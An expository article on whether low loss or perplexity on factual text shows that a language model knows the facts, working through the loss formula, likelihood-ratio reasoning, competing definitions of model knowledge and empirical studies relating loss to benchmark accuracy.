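# Does low loss on factual text show that a language model has acquired the knowledge?

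## How loss is measured, and the argument from low loss to knowledge

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by computing a probability for each possible continuation of a passage. Developers train it on very large collections of writing by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the words people actually wrote become more probable. Much of that writing states facts, such as when someone was born, where a river ends or which country a treaty bound. A trained model can often answer questions about such facts without being given a document to consult, so it has evidently picked up something from the text. Researchers and developers often go further and treat good prediction of a factual text as a sign that the model has learned the facts in it.

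Loss is the usual measure of prediction error, and it is low when the model gave high probability to the words that came next. It is an attractive measure of knowledge because it is easy to compute and requires no exam questions or human graders. Whether it is a good one depends on several assumptions, any of which may be false.

### Scoring a sentence

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and splits the rest between the other two words.

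To score the model on an existing text, one looks up the probability it gave to each token that really came next, takes the logarithm, reverses the sign and averages:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

T is the number of tokens scored, x_t is the token at position t, and the term after the logarithm is the probability of that token given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these terms, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by T removes the effect of length.

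Take the sentence "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815." Suppose that each word and the full stop count as one token each, and that the name is given as the opening. Two models, A and B, assign the following invented probabilities to the remaining seven tokens.

| Token | A: probability | A: loss | B: probability | B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| born | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
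| in | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| London | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 1815 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.72 | | 0.64 |

These losses use the natural logarithm, so they are measured in nats. Base-2 logarithms would give the losses in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so model A's average of 0.72 nats is 1.04 bits.

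Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, exp(L), when the loss is in nats, so it gives the same information on another scale. Model A's perplexity is 2.06, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens, and model B's is 1.89. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity is very sensitive to how a model's tokenizer splits the text. If A's tokenizer split "1815" into two tokens while the sentence as a whole kept the same probability, the average would cover eight tokens instead of seven and the perplexity would fall to 1.88, although the model predicted the sentence no better. It is therefore safest to compare perplexity between models that share a tokenizer.

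The formula uses only the probability of the true token. Model A gives 1815 a probability of 0.2, and the other 0.8 could be spread thinly across a hundred other years or fall mostly on 1816. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, choosing the most probable token would produce the wrong year.

Loss is measured with teacher forcing, which means that the scorer always supplies the true preceding text, whatever the model would have written. After "Ada Lovelace was", model A might well have continued with "an English mathematician" and never given a date. The scorer supplies "born in London in" anyway and then reads off the probability of "1815". Loss therefore measures how well a model predicts each token when given the true text before it. A person who asks the model a question supplies much less of the text leading up to the answer, and in a longer answer each token that the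 model writes becomes part of the context for the next.

### Which text, and which stage of training

Standard evaluations compute perplexity on text that was not in the model's training data. On training text, loss may also be low because the model has fitted that particular string of words. In the extreme case, known as verbatim memorisation, the model can continue the text word for word from its opening. In practice, it is hard to keep test text out of the training data, which comes largely from the web, where test material often appears too.

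Facts also complicate the distinction. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences from which a model could learn by predicting the last word, including "The square root of 4 is 2" and one that names Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*. A model that has learned some arithmetic can predict a square root it has never seen, but no general rule gives the author of a book or the year someone was born. If a model correctly predicts such a fact in an unseen text, it learned the fact from other training text, inferred it from the passage, or guessed. People who want to know whether a particular document taught the model a particular fact often look at the loss on that same document, where it is hardest to separate learning the fact from fitting the string.

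The stage of training at which loss is measured also matters. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous corpus. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. One form of fine-tuning, instruction tuning, applies the same next-token loss to instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment follows, using reward-based methods to train the model towards responses that people preferred, so it does not aim directly at predicting documents. Continued pre-training resumes next-token training on new documents, as if they had been added to the end of the original corpus. It is a common way to bring a model up to date, and falling loss on the new documents is the natural thing to watch.

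### From low loss to knowledge

The inference from loss to knowledge has five steps:

1. The text states a fact, F.
2. The model has low loss on the text.
3. The fact tokens, such as the year in a sentence about a birth, share in that low loss.
4. Only possession of F would make those tokens predictable.
5. Possessing F in the sense needed to predict the text is possessing it in the sense claimed.

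Therefore the model knows F.

At least two working practices rely on this reasoning, usually in a shortened form. According to Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, developers judge continued pre-training by how much it reduces loss, assuming that lower perplexity reflects that the model has learned the facts. The paper's own experiments contradict this assumption. Researchers who edit a model's weights to change a single fact commonly score the edit by whether the new statement has become more probable than the old one.

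Step 1 requires the statement to be true. Next-token training does not enforce truth, so a model can reach low loss on a false sentence as readily as on a true one. Step 2 requires a baseline, because no particular loss value marks the point where knowledge begins. One reasonable baseline is the same model's loss before it trained on the text.

The average in step 3 can mislead. In the table above, model B has lower loss, and therefore lower perplexity, but model A gives the correct year four times the probability that B does. B's advantage comes from "was", "born" and "in", which belong to the style of a biography. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond Perplexity* that frequent tokens and local syntactic regularities dominate perplexity, so a change in what a model has absorbed about rare facts may barely affect it.

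Zibakhsh and colleagues propose a test that, like loss, takes little compute, but compares the probabilities of a true and a false continuation. A stronger model reads a passage from the training corpus and writes two continuations of a short context, alike in length and style, only one of which agrees with the passage. In one item, a fungus's North American range extends either north to Alaska or only to the southern United States. The model under test passes the item if it gives the true continuation the higher probability. A model given the source paragraph chose correctly 99.56 per cent of the time, while ordinary pre-trained models without it performed near chance, so the items appear to be answerable from the passage and hard to answer from style. This partly supports step 3. It leaves step 5 open, as Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may give a true continuation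 a higher probability than one particular false one and still write something else when it generates freely.

Text that models generate can also be more fluent but less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with and without differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single training record can influence a model. The private models' output often had lower average perplexity, but the non-private models scored higher on FactScore, a measure of factual accuracy. The study measured perplexity on generated text rather than on a fixed passage, so the result bears only indirectly on step 3.

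The argument depends mainly on steps 4 and 5. Jurafsky and Martin's list of sentences also includes "The professor said that he", from which a model may learn to associate professors with men. That association also lowers the loss, but it is a shortcut, meaning a rule that lets a model score well without having the property the test is meant to measure. Step 4 is false wherever a shortcut also predicts the fact tokens. Step 5 depends on what "knows" means, and people who say that a model knows when Lovelace was born usually mean more than that it predicts the year well at the end of one particular sentence.

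### How strong the evidence is

Few people who rely on loss would insist on the word "only" in step 4. They would make the more defensible claim that low loss is good evidence, which measurement theory can make precise. Psychologists, who also measure things they cannot observe directly, ask whether a test has construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to language models and explains it as what determines whether a measurement accurately reflects what it is intended to measure. Validity in this sense applies to a particular claim, and stronger claims need more evidence, a premise that *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes as shared by such work. For example, a loss figure may be excellent evidence that a model can complete a sentence but poor evidence that it can answer a question.

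The strength of evidence for one hypothesis over another can take the form of a ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives the rule: an observation supports one hypothesis over a rival if and only if it is more probable on the first than on the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For the present case the ratio is

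P(low loss, if the model knows F) / P(low loss, if it does not).

These are probabilities of the test result, and they should not be confused with the token probabilities from which the loss itself comes.

Suppose 100 models know F and 100 do not, and that 90 of the first group and 30 of the second have low loss on the text. The ratio of these rates is 0.9/0.3, or 3. Of the 120 models with low loss, 90 know F, so low loss raises the chance that a model knows F from 50 to 75 per cent. If only 10 in every 100 models knew F, the same ratio would raise the chance from 10 to 25 per cent.

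The ratio depends heavily on the figure of 30. "The model does not know F" covers several situations, which makes it a composite hypothesis. The 30 might arise because 25 of the 100 ignorant models have a shortcut that gives low loss nine times in ten, while the other 75 get low loss one time in ten. On a text that offers no shortcut, only 10 of the 100 would have low loss, and the ratio would rise to 9. If every ignorant model had the shortcut, 90 would have low loss, the ratio would be 1, and low loss would be no evidence, however low it was. Some statisticians, the likelihoodists, refuse to compute ratios for composite hypotheses because the answer depends on how one weights the situations they cover. The classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects the rule altogether. There are no agreed values for these probabilities for language models, so the ratio is most useful for making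 anyone who cites a low loss say how often a model without the fact would have achieved it.

### From high loss to ignorance

The original argument does not support the converse inference, which people also make, from high loss to absence of knowledge. According to step 4, a model can predict the fact tokens only if it possesses F. The converse requires a different claim, that a model possessing F would predict those tokens in this text, and neither claim implies the other. It also requires high loss on the fact tokens themselves, not just on the words around them. Its version of step 5 is harder to establish too, because "the model does not know F" is a claim about every way of asking, and a single context in which the model produces the fact would refute it.

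In the figures above, high loss is stronger evidence of ignorance than low loss is of knowledge. Ten of the models that know F have high loss, as do 70 of those that do not, so high loss favours ignorance by a ratio of 7. Low loss on the same test favours knowledge by a ratio of only 3. If the text used an unfamiliar format and half of the models that know F had high loss as a result, the ratio of 7 would drop to 1.4.

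Work on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, relies on the converse, that high loss on a text shows the model lacks the knowledge in it. In its theoretical analysis, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) allows the average log-likelihood of reference answers, which is loss with the sign reversed, to serve as a knowledge score, and counts a target as forgotten once the score falls to a threshold. *BLADE* (2026) maximises a model's perplexity on the material to be forgotten, and treats the resulting output, which is sometimes not language at all, as a signal of "absent knowledge". The same discussion also refers to "suppressed knowledge", which may still be in the weights, and high perplexity alone cannot distinguish it from absent knowledge.

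Researchers who try to keep hazardous knowledge out of models rely on similar measurements. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used ordinary biology as a stand-in for dangerous material. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia so that articles labelled as biology changed only a small reserved portion of the weights, then set that portion to zero. They measured removal by how much the loss rose on biology articles kept out of training. Deleting part of a network can raise the loss superficially by making the relevant words extremely improbable in every context, so they first fitted a correction to the token scores. They also examined the loss token by token, in case a few extreme values were inflating the average, and found that the increase was spread broadly across the biology text.

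In a smaller experiment, with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues used loss to estimate how much a model had learned. One model's training data included 144 million tokens of Spanish that the labels had missed. After the removal step, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They concluded that it had gained about as much information on Spanish as those 965,000 tokens would provide. This comparison used uncorrected losses, so some of the apparent removal may be superficial, which their correction is meant to exclude. Their models were too small to give meaningful results on question tests of dangerous knowledge, and they describe loss as a proxy that may not reflect how a model performs on tasks.

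## What it means to say that a model knows a fact

Whether step 5 of the argument holds depends on what "know" means. Researchers use the word for anything from producing an answer once, under favourable conditions, to meeting philosophers' standards for human knowledge.

### Producing the answer in some context

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, use the least demanding definition. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, (s, r, a), for example (Ada Lovelace, born in, London). A model knows the fact if

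there is a context x_1 … x_(n−1) such that f(x_1 … x_(n−1), s, r) = a,

where f is the token that the model predicts next. If no context has this effect, the model does not know the fact. Nobody can try every context, so in their experiments Gong and colleagues put solved examples in front of the question and count a fact as known if at least one such prompt produces the right answer.

The context must not contain the answer, since a model that had just read "London" could copy it. This rule still allows other clues, such as a mention of the city on the Thames where Parliament sits. A model might then name London without having any record of Lovelace's birth.

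### Completing one sentence

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) gives an older and very influential definition that fixes the context in advance. Under this definition, a model knows a fact such as (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can predict the missing word in a sentence that expresses it, such as "Dante was born in ___". Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for most relations, accepted only single-token answers and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words. The largest version of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, ranked the right word first for 32.3 per cent of a large set of facts from Wikidata, and among its top ten for around 60 per cent. For "Hamburg Airport is named after ___" it ranked "Hess" first and "Hamburg" fourth.

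Petroni and colleagues found that changing the template could improve or worsen the results, and concluded that their test measures a lower bound on what a model knows. They also warned that BERT might have learned which words occur together without "understanding" the sentences. Correct answers produced this way could make the score too high, which weakens the claim that it is a lower bound. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a later review, gives reason to take this warning seriously. It reports that BERT's accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements to the prompts.

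*Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines mastery of a fact as answering the corresponding question correctly. The question can take any equivalent form, but the paper does not specify whether the model must answer one form correctly or all of them.

### Answering every wording

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, make that choice explicit. Let Q be the set of questions that express a fact, and ε a threshold above 0.5. They sort facts into three classes:

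- Prompt-agnostic: the probability of the right answer exceeds ε for every question in Q.
- Unanswerable: it is below ε for every question in Q.
- Prompt-sensitive: neither of these holds, so the model succeeds on some wordings and fails on others.

Many facts are prompt-sensitive, meaning that a model answers correctly under some wordings but not others. When Yin and colleagues chose one wording at random, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 answered correctly for 34.43 per cent of the facts in one dataset. When they counted success on any available wording, it answered correctly for 54.78 per cent. So for at least a fifth of the facts, whether the model answered correctly depended on the wording. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) cites the distinction between prompt-sensitive facts and other facts to explain how a model can fail a paraphrase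 of a question it could otherwise answer.

The claim that a model answers correctly in at least one context needs different evidence from the claim that it does so in all equivalent contexts. One success establishes the first claim and one failure refutes the second, regardless of how other attempts turn out.

The "some context" condition suits claims about storage, or encoding. If the context did not supply the answer and the model was not guessing, the answer must have come from the weights. Failures with other wordings may mean only that those wordings did not trigger the answer. The "every wording" condition suits claims about knowledge better, because a fact is what differently worded statements of it have in common. A model that completes "Ada Lovelace was born in" but fails on "Which city was Lovelace's birthplace?" has linked an answer to a particular string of words. Taken literally,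 the condition is too strict for people as well as models, since either can know a fact without understanding a question about it in Finnish or in cipher. A reasonable version covers only wordings that the model can otherwise handle.

The 2024 survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* names the two conditions separately. A fact is within a model's parametric boundary if at least one wording gets the model to produce it. It is within the outward boundary if the model answers correctly for every wording in the limited set available for testing. Testing more wordings can therefore only reduce the number of facts found within the outward boundary and increase the number found within the parametric boundary.

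### Getting related facts right

Someone who knows that a footballer has changed clubs normally also knows other things that follow from it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that apply this idea to edited models. After an edit moves a player to a new team, the tests check whether the model also gives the right league and country of residence. A definition of knowledge based on these tests requires correct answers about the fact itself and about closely related facts, usually those one or two steps away.

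There is no agreed way to choose which related facts to test. Most of them also depend on a second piece of information. A model that gives the right club but the wrong league may not know which league the club plays in, so a fair test would check that first.

### Philosophical standards

Philosophers usually distinguish knowing something from merely being right about it. On the traditional definition, a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) argues that these conditions are not enough. In one of its examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job and, unknown to him, he also has ten coins in his pocket.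 His belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), almost all epistemologists accept such counterexamples, and no replacement definition has won wide acceptance. The entry also describes a possible "lightweight" sense of knowledge that requires only true belief. For example, a teacher might count students as knowing that Vienna is the capital of Austria if they just answer "Vienna". Fill-in-the-blank tests measure something close to this kind of knowledge.

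Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and surveyed researchers about them. They recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts and received 105 responses, 50.4 per cent from philosophers and 36.2 per cent from computer scientists. Respondents read a story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated five statements about what it takes to know this on a scale from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The table counts ratings of 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

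| Definition | A model knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p and everything p implies, and nothing that implies p is false | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and there is some interpretable justification, such as a rationale | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
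| Knowledge as a basic state | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | the model probably has true belief in p and in the relevant facts that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

"Believes" here means that the model has high confidence in p compared with the other values p could take. An appendix restates the definitions in epistemic logic, where □p stands for "knows p" and ◇p for "believes p". The true-belief version uses a stronger operator, ◇⁺, with the rule ◇⁺p → ((p → q) → ◇⁺q), so a model that believes p in this sense must also believe whatever p implies. The predictive version requires only that, if q follows from p, the probability that the model believes q exceeds, say, 0.95.

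The survey figures are a rough guide because there were only about 38 computer scientists, so each accounts for two to three percentage points. The statement about true belief also left out the condition about implications, so respondents judged a simpler definition than the one in the table. Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54 per cent of the philosophers answered no and 11 per cent yes, while 31 per cent of the computer scientists answered no and 34 per cent yes. Larger shares, 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists, thought that such models could have knowledge in theory.

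A small test by Fierro and colleagues shows that a model can know a fact under some definitions but not others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict one another, so the model fails the true-belief definition for "platypuses are mammals". It meets the justified definition because its step-by-step explanation was sound, and the predictive definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right for most mammals. The true-belief definition may be too strict to be useful, since many people would probably give the same four answers and nobody believes every consequence of what they believe.

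A more basic objection is that language models have no beliefs at all. *The Polite Liar* (2025) takes this view and proposes to judge a model's outputs as claims to knowledge without attributing any mental state to the model. Anyone who accepts this objection has to rely on the definitions that refer only to behaviour.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a woman who reads no Finnish has learned a Finnish encyclopedia entry by heart. Given its opening, she can continue it without a mistake, and her loss on it, if it could be measured, would be close to zero. She satisfies the "some context" definition, and also the single-sentence definition if the sentence comes from the entry. She cannot answer a reworded question. If she had also memorised the rewordings and the related facts, she would pass tests of those too, so such tests are informative only when the questions are new. Definitions that require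 belief exclude her in either case, because she does not believe what the sentences state.

A lucky guess can also produce the right answer, and philosophers generally deny that it is knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several who do, including Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain. Luck is a particular problem for the "some context" definition, because it allows repeated attempts. A guesser with a 1 per cent chance of success on each of 100 independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of being right at least once. Rewording the question can expose guesses that vary, but not those that follow a rule. A model that answers "London" to every question about a birthplace is right about Lovelace in every wording, so the problem shows only when it is asked about other people. In Petroni and colleagues' Wikidata test, a baseline that always gave the most frequent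 answer for each relation was right 22 per cent of the time.

Low confidence does not prove that an answer is a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Colin Radford's example of Albert, who correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 but thinks he is guessing. He also gets most of the other history questions right, which suggests that he learned the dates and still remembers them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date but doesn't believe it. Other philosophers dispute both claims.

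Someone who recognises an answer but cannot recall it has retained something, yet she fails every definition that requires her to produce the answer. The "some context" definition excludes contexts that contain the answer, so offering it as one of several options would not help her. A definition based on how a model internally ranks right and wrong answers would give her credit. Yin and colleagues found that asking a model whether a statement is true is an unreliable test of recognition. LLaMA2 accepted at least one wording of 44 per cent of the true facts in one dataset, and of 36 per cent of the false ones in another. The researchers attribute this to a preference for answering "true".

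The last case comes from Fierro and colleagues, who ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he resides in Miami. It can on every definition up to and including "every wording". It can also on the true-belief definition, because a player may live outside the city his club is named after, so the club does not strictly imply the city. The related-facts and predictive definitions could count the missing city against the model, since players usually live near their clubs. This is more convincing if the model also knows where the club is based and still cannot suggest a likely city, because it then has the information it needs and fails to use it.

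### Knowing that and knowing how

Ryle (1945) argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that having information is different from being able to use it. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches an opponent many rules and tactical maxims. The opponent can recite them all and still play stupidly. He may have only learned the maxims by heart, but Ryle argued that even an opponent who thought seriously about a maxim might not see that it applied to the position in front of him. Teaching him a further truth about when to apply it would not help, because he would then have to know how to apply that one, and so on without end.

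Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, later raised doubts about whether there are two types of knowledge here. Research on language models still makes a similar division. Wang and colleagues, for instance, separate memorisation from comprehension and application. On Ryle's view, a model that answers every question about a fact but cannot reason with it may know the fact but lack a skill. On the related-facts definition, it may not know the fact at all. Either description is acceptable as long as nobody infers the skill from a test of recall.

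Predicting text is a skill, so low loss most directly shows that the model knows how to continue a particular text.

### Low loss under each definition

In the table below, low loss means that the model gave the fact tokens a combined probability above one half, or a total loss below 0.69 nats. Each of those tokens must then have been the model's most probable next token. The table also assumes that the statement is true and that the preceding text does not reveal the answer.

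| Definition of knowing the fact | Low loss is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some context brings out the answer | Sufficient, not necessary | The text is itself such a context, and another may work where it fails |
| The model completes one fill-in-the-blank sentence | Sufficient if the text is that sentence; not necessary | An answer can rank first with a probability well below one half |
| The model answers every wording | Necessary if the text counts as one of the wordings; not sufficient | One failure refutes the claim, but one success leaves the other wordings untested |
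| The model also gets related facts right | Necessary on the same condition; not sufficient | The related facts remain untested too |
| True belief, or predictive success | Neither | Loss on one text does not test what follows from the fact, and a model may favour the right answer over its rivals but expect different phrasing |
| Justified true belief, or intellectual virtue | Neither | Loss does not reveal how the model reached the answer, and a model may have good grounds but expect different phrasing |
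| The fact is in a knowledge bank | Neither, unless the bank is simply whatever the model outputs, in which case it is sufficient | Researchers have not identified a separate store of knowledge in ordinary models |
| The model knows how to use the fact | Neither | Continuing a text and applying what it states are different skills |

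## What low loss does establish

Low loss is most convincing as evidence of knowledge when a fact is arbitrary, so that nothing else the model has learned would help predict it. Real birth dates are nearly arbitrary. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made them fully arbitrary by inventing people and choosing their details at random. They drew each birth date from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which gives 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 equally likely dates.

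### How much information a date carries

A model that has learned the range of dates but nothing about a particular person can do no better on average than to give every date a probability of 1/67,200. Its total loss on the date, meaning the sum over the tokens for the month, day and year, is then the natural logarithm of 67,200, or about 11.1 nats (16 bits). If a model's total loss on someone's date is only 0.1 nats, it gave the true date a probability of 0.90, so about 99 per cent of the 11.1 nats must have been available to it when it made the prediction. That information must have come from the weights or the preceding text. If the preceding text does not reveal the date, the weights must hold it in some form.

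An uninformed model is very unlikely to give the true date a high probability by luck. Its probabilities across all the dates add up to no more than one, so the true date gets at most 1/67,200 on average. The model can therefore give the true date a probability of 0.90 for at most one person in about 61,000. If a model that has stored the date reaches that level nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio in favor of storage is about 55,000.

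Low loss is much weaker evidence of knowledge when there are few possible answers. A fact with two equally likely values carries only 0.69 nats. A model that gives one value a probability of 0.90 for everybody will have a loss of 0.1 nats on half the people without knowing anything about them, so the ratio is about 2. Testing the model on many people shows that it lacks the knowledge, because its loss on the other half is 2.35 nats and its average is 1.23, worse than an even guess. Most real facts lie between these two cases. General knowledge narrows the range of plausible answers, so the right baseline is the loss of a good predictor that lacks the fact.

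### What the average conceals

Step 3 of the argument assumes that the loss is also low on the fact tokens. Suppose a 500-token document contains two such dates, and a model learns the document's style in training, which lowers its loss by an average of 0.05 nats per token. The table compares this reduction with the reduction from learning both dates perfectly.

| What the model learned | Fall in total loss (nats) | Fall in mean loss (nats per token) |
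|---|---|---|
| The style, and neither date | 25.0 | 0.050 |
| Both dates, and nothing else | 22.2 | 0.044 |
| One date, and nothing else | 11.1 | 0.022 |

A developer who watched only the mean loss would see the largest improvement in the model that had learned no dates. The mean loss can also rise while a model learns a fact. If the model learned one date but got worse at predicting the style by 0.03 nats per token, its total loss would rise by about 4 nats.

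Allen-Zhu and Li reject the average for this reason. Their biographies contain phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", which give no information about the person, so they count only the loss on the fact tokens. They add up these losses instead of averaging them so that the result doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits a date. Shilov and colleagues took a similar precaution by checking removed biology knowledge token by token.

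Even loss on the fact tokens has to be compared with a baseline. If a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens starts by treating all tokens as equally likely, its total loss on a three-token date is 32.5 nats. Learning that a month, a day and a year belong in those positions reduces this to 11.1 nats, but the model still has no information about any particular person. Only the drop below 11.1 nats reflects information about a person's date.

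In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result for a class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If such a model predicts even one text accurately and confidently, there must be another text on which its perplexity is very low but its prediction is wrong. In a long text, one wrong prediction can have little effect on the mean loss. If the model gives the true token a probability of 0.4 and a false one 0.6, the loss on that token is 0.92 nats, which adds less than 0.001 to the mean over 1,000 tokens. They also found that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy.

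### Comparing true and false continuations

One way to avoid the averaging problem is to compare two texts that differ mainly in the fact. Zibakhsh and colleagues do this with true and false continuations in their Knowledge Retention Test. In one item, the name of the English town of Oldham comes from the Old Norse name "Aldehulme" in the true continuation and from "Aldenhume" in the false one. The words before that point are the same in both, so their probabilities cancel out.

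The test compares the two continuations by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each, up to the length of the shorter one, so that the difference in length does not affect the result. It takes two runs of the model per item and does not require the model to follow instructions, so developers can use it throughout training.

Zibakhsh and colleagues tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With the same number of added weights, the model consistently scored higher when those weights were in its feed-forward layers than in its attention layers. They report that perplexity did not distinguish the two arrangements. A model with 8 billion parameters scored higher than the smaller one both before and after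 fine-tuning.

Passing a single item is weak evidence of knowledge, since an uninformed model passes half the time. Twenty passes in a row would happen by chance about once in a million attempts if the items are independent. The most useful figure is the pass rate over many items, compared with the same model's rate before training. Ambiguous items or false continuations that are easy to reject could inflate the pass rate, although the scores with and without the source paragraph suggest that such items are rare. The score also leaves out the decisive word if it comes after the cut-off in the longer continuation. Zibakhsh and colleagues leave open whether higher scores correlate with better answers on ordinary question benchmarks.

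### Loss and ability across models

Loss also has statistical support, because models with lower loss usually do better on tests of knowledge. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks. A good predictor can compress text by giving short codes to probable words, and the compressed length in bits is essentially the total loss. Huang and colleagues divided this length by the number of characters to compare models with different tokenizers, and they chose recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

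The correlation between loss and average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. For TriviaQA, a collection of closed-book trivia questions, it was −0.951. For knowledge and common sense, a straight line predicted a model's score to within about two percentage points.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found an even closer relationship between loss and benchmark scores among models that shared a training corpus, tokenizer and design. Models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters scored about the same when they had the same loss, and the correlation between loss and TriviaQA score was −0.994. But on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. That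 threshold is specific to their corpus and tokenizer.

Research since then has mostly confirmed the overall trend. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with different strategies, all fell on a single curve relating loss to benchmark results. But for TriviaQA and some other benchmarks, the study replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct answer because small models' accuracy was close to chance, so that part of the result relates one kind of loss to another. The substitution has a practical justification, since *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably from one stage of training to the next and that loss on the answers gives smoother trends.

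Loss is less dependable for ranking individual models. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared a baseline with seven variants, all with 150 million parameters. Every variant had higher average accuracy than the baseline, but ranking by loss did not give the same order as ranking by accuracy. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) covered fine-tuned models, which Huang and colleagues had left out, and found rank correlations between loss and judged quality of −0.38 to −0.88.

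Models with lower loss performed worse in some recent comparisons. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models with lower pre-training loss did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a model with 64 wide layers had much lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers, but slightly worse benchmark results.

### From many models to one fact

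Even a perfect correlation between loss and accuracy across models would not show that a particular model knows a particular fact. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and another, with lower loss, answers 70. The lower loss predicts the second model's higher score but not which questions it gets right, so the second model could still miss 30 questions that the first answers correctly.

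The correlation also depends on a large amount of suitable text. Huang and colleagues found that it grew stronger as they used more text, up to about 3 million characters. A short biography has only a few thousand. The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the subject of the benchmark, such as when they used computer code to predict scores on general knowledge.

A model can reach low loss on millions of characters of unseen writing only by learning a great deal that applies widely, but it can reach low loss on a single training document by memorising the wording. Du and colleagues make a related distinction between loss on the right answer to a question and average training loss. The probability that a model gives the right answer is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the total loss on that answer given the question. Average training loss often moves in the same direction as ℓ, but the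 two are not the same.

### Measuring probabilities instead of asking

A question tests both whether a model has the information and whether it can report it, so asking the model isn't an obvious improvement on measuring its loss. Hu and Levy (2023) tried to separate the two in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. One way to test whether a model has learned English grammar is to give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Another is to quote the same words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

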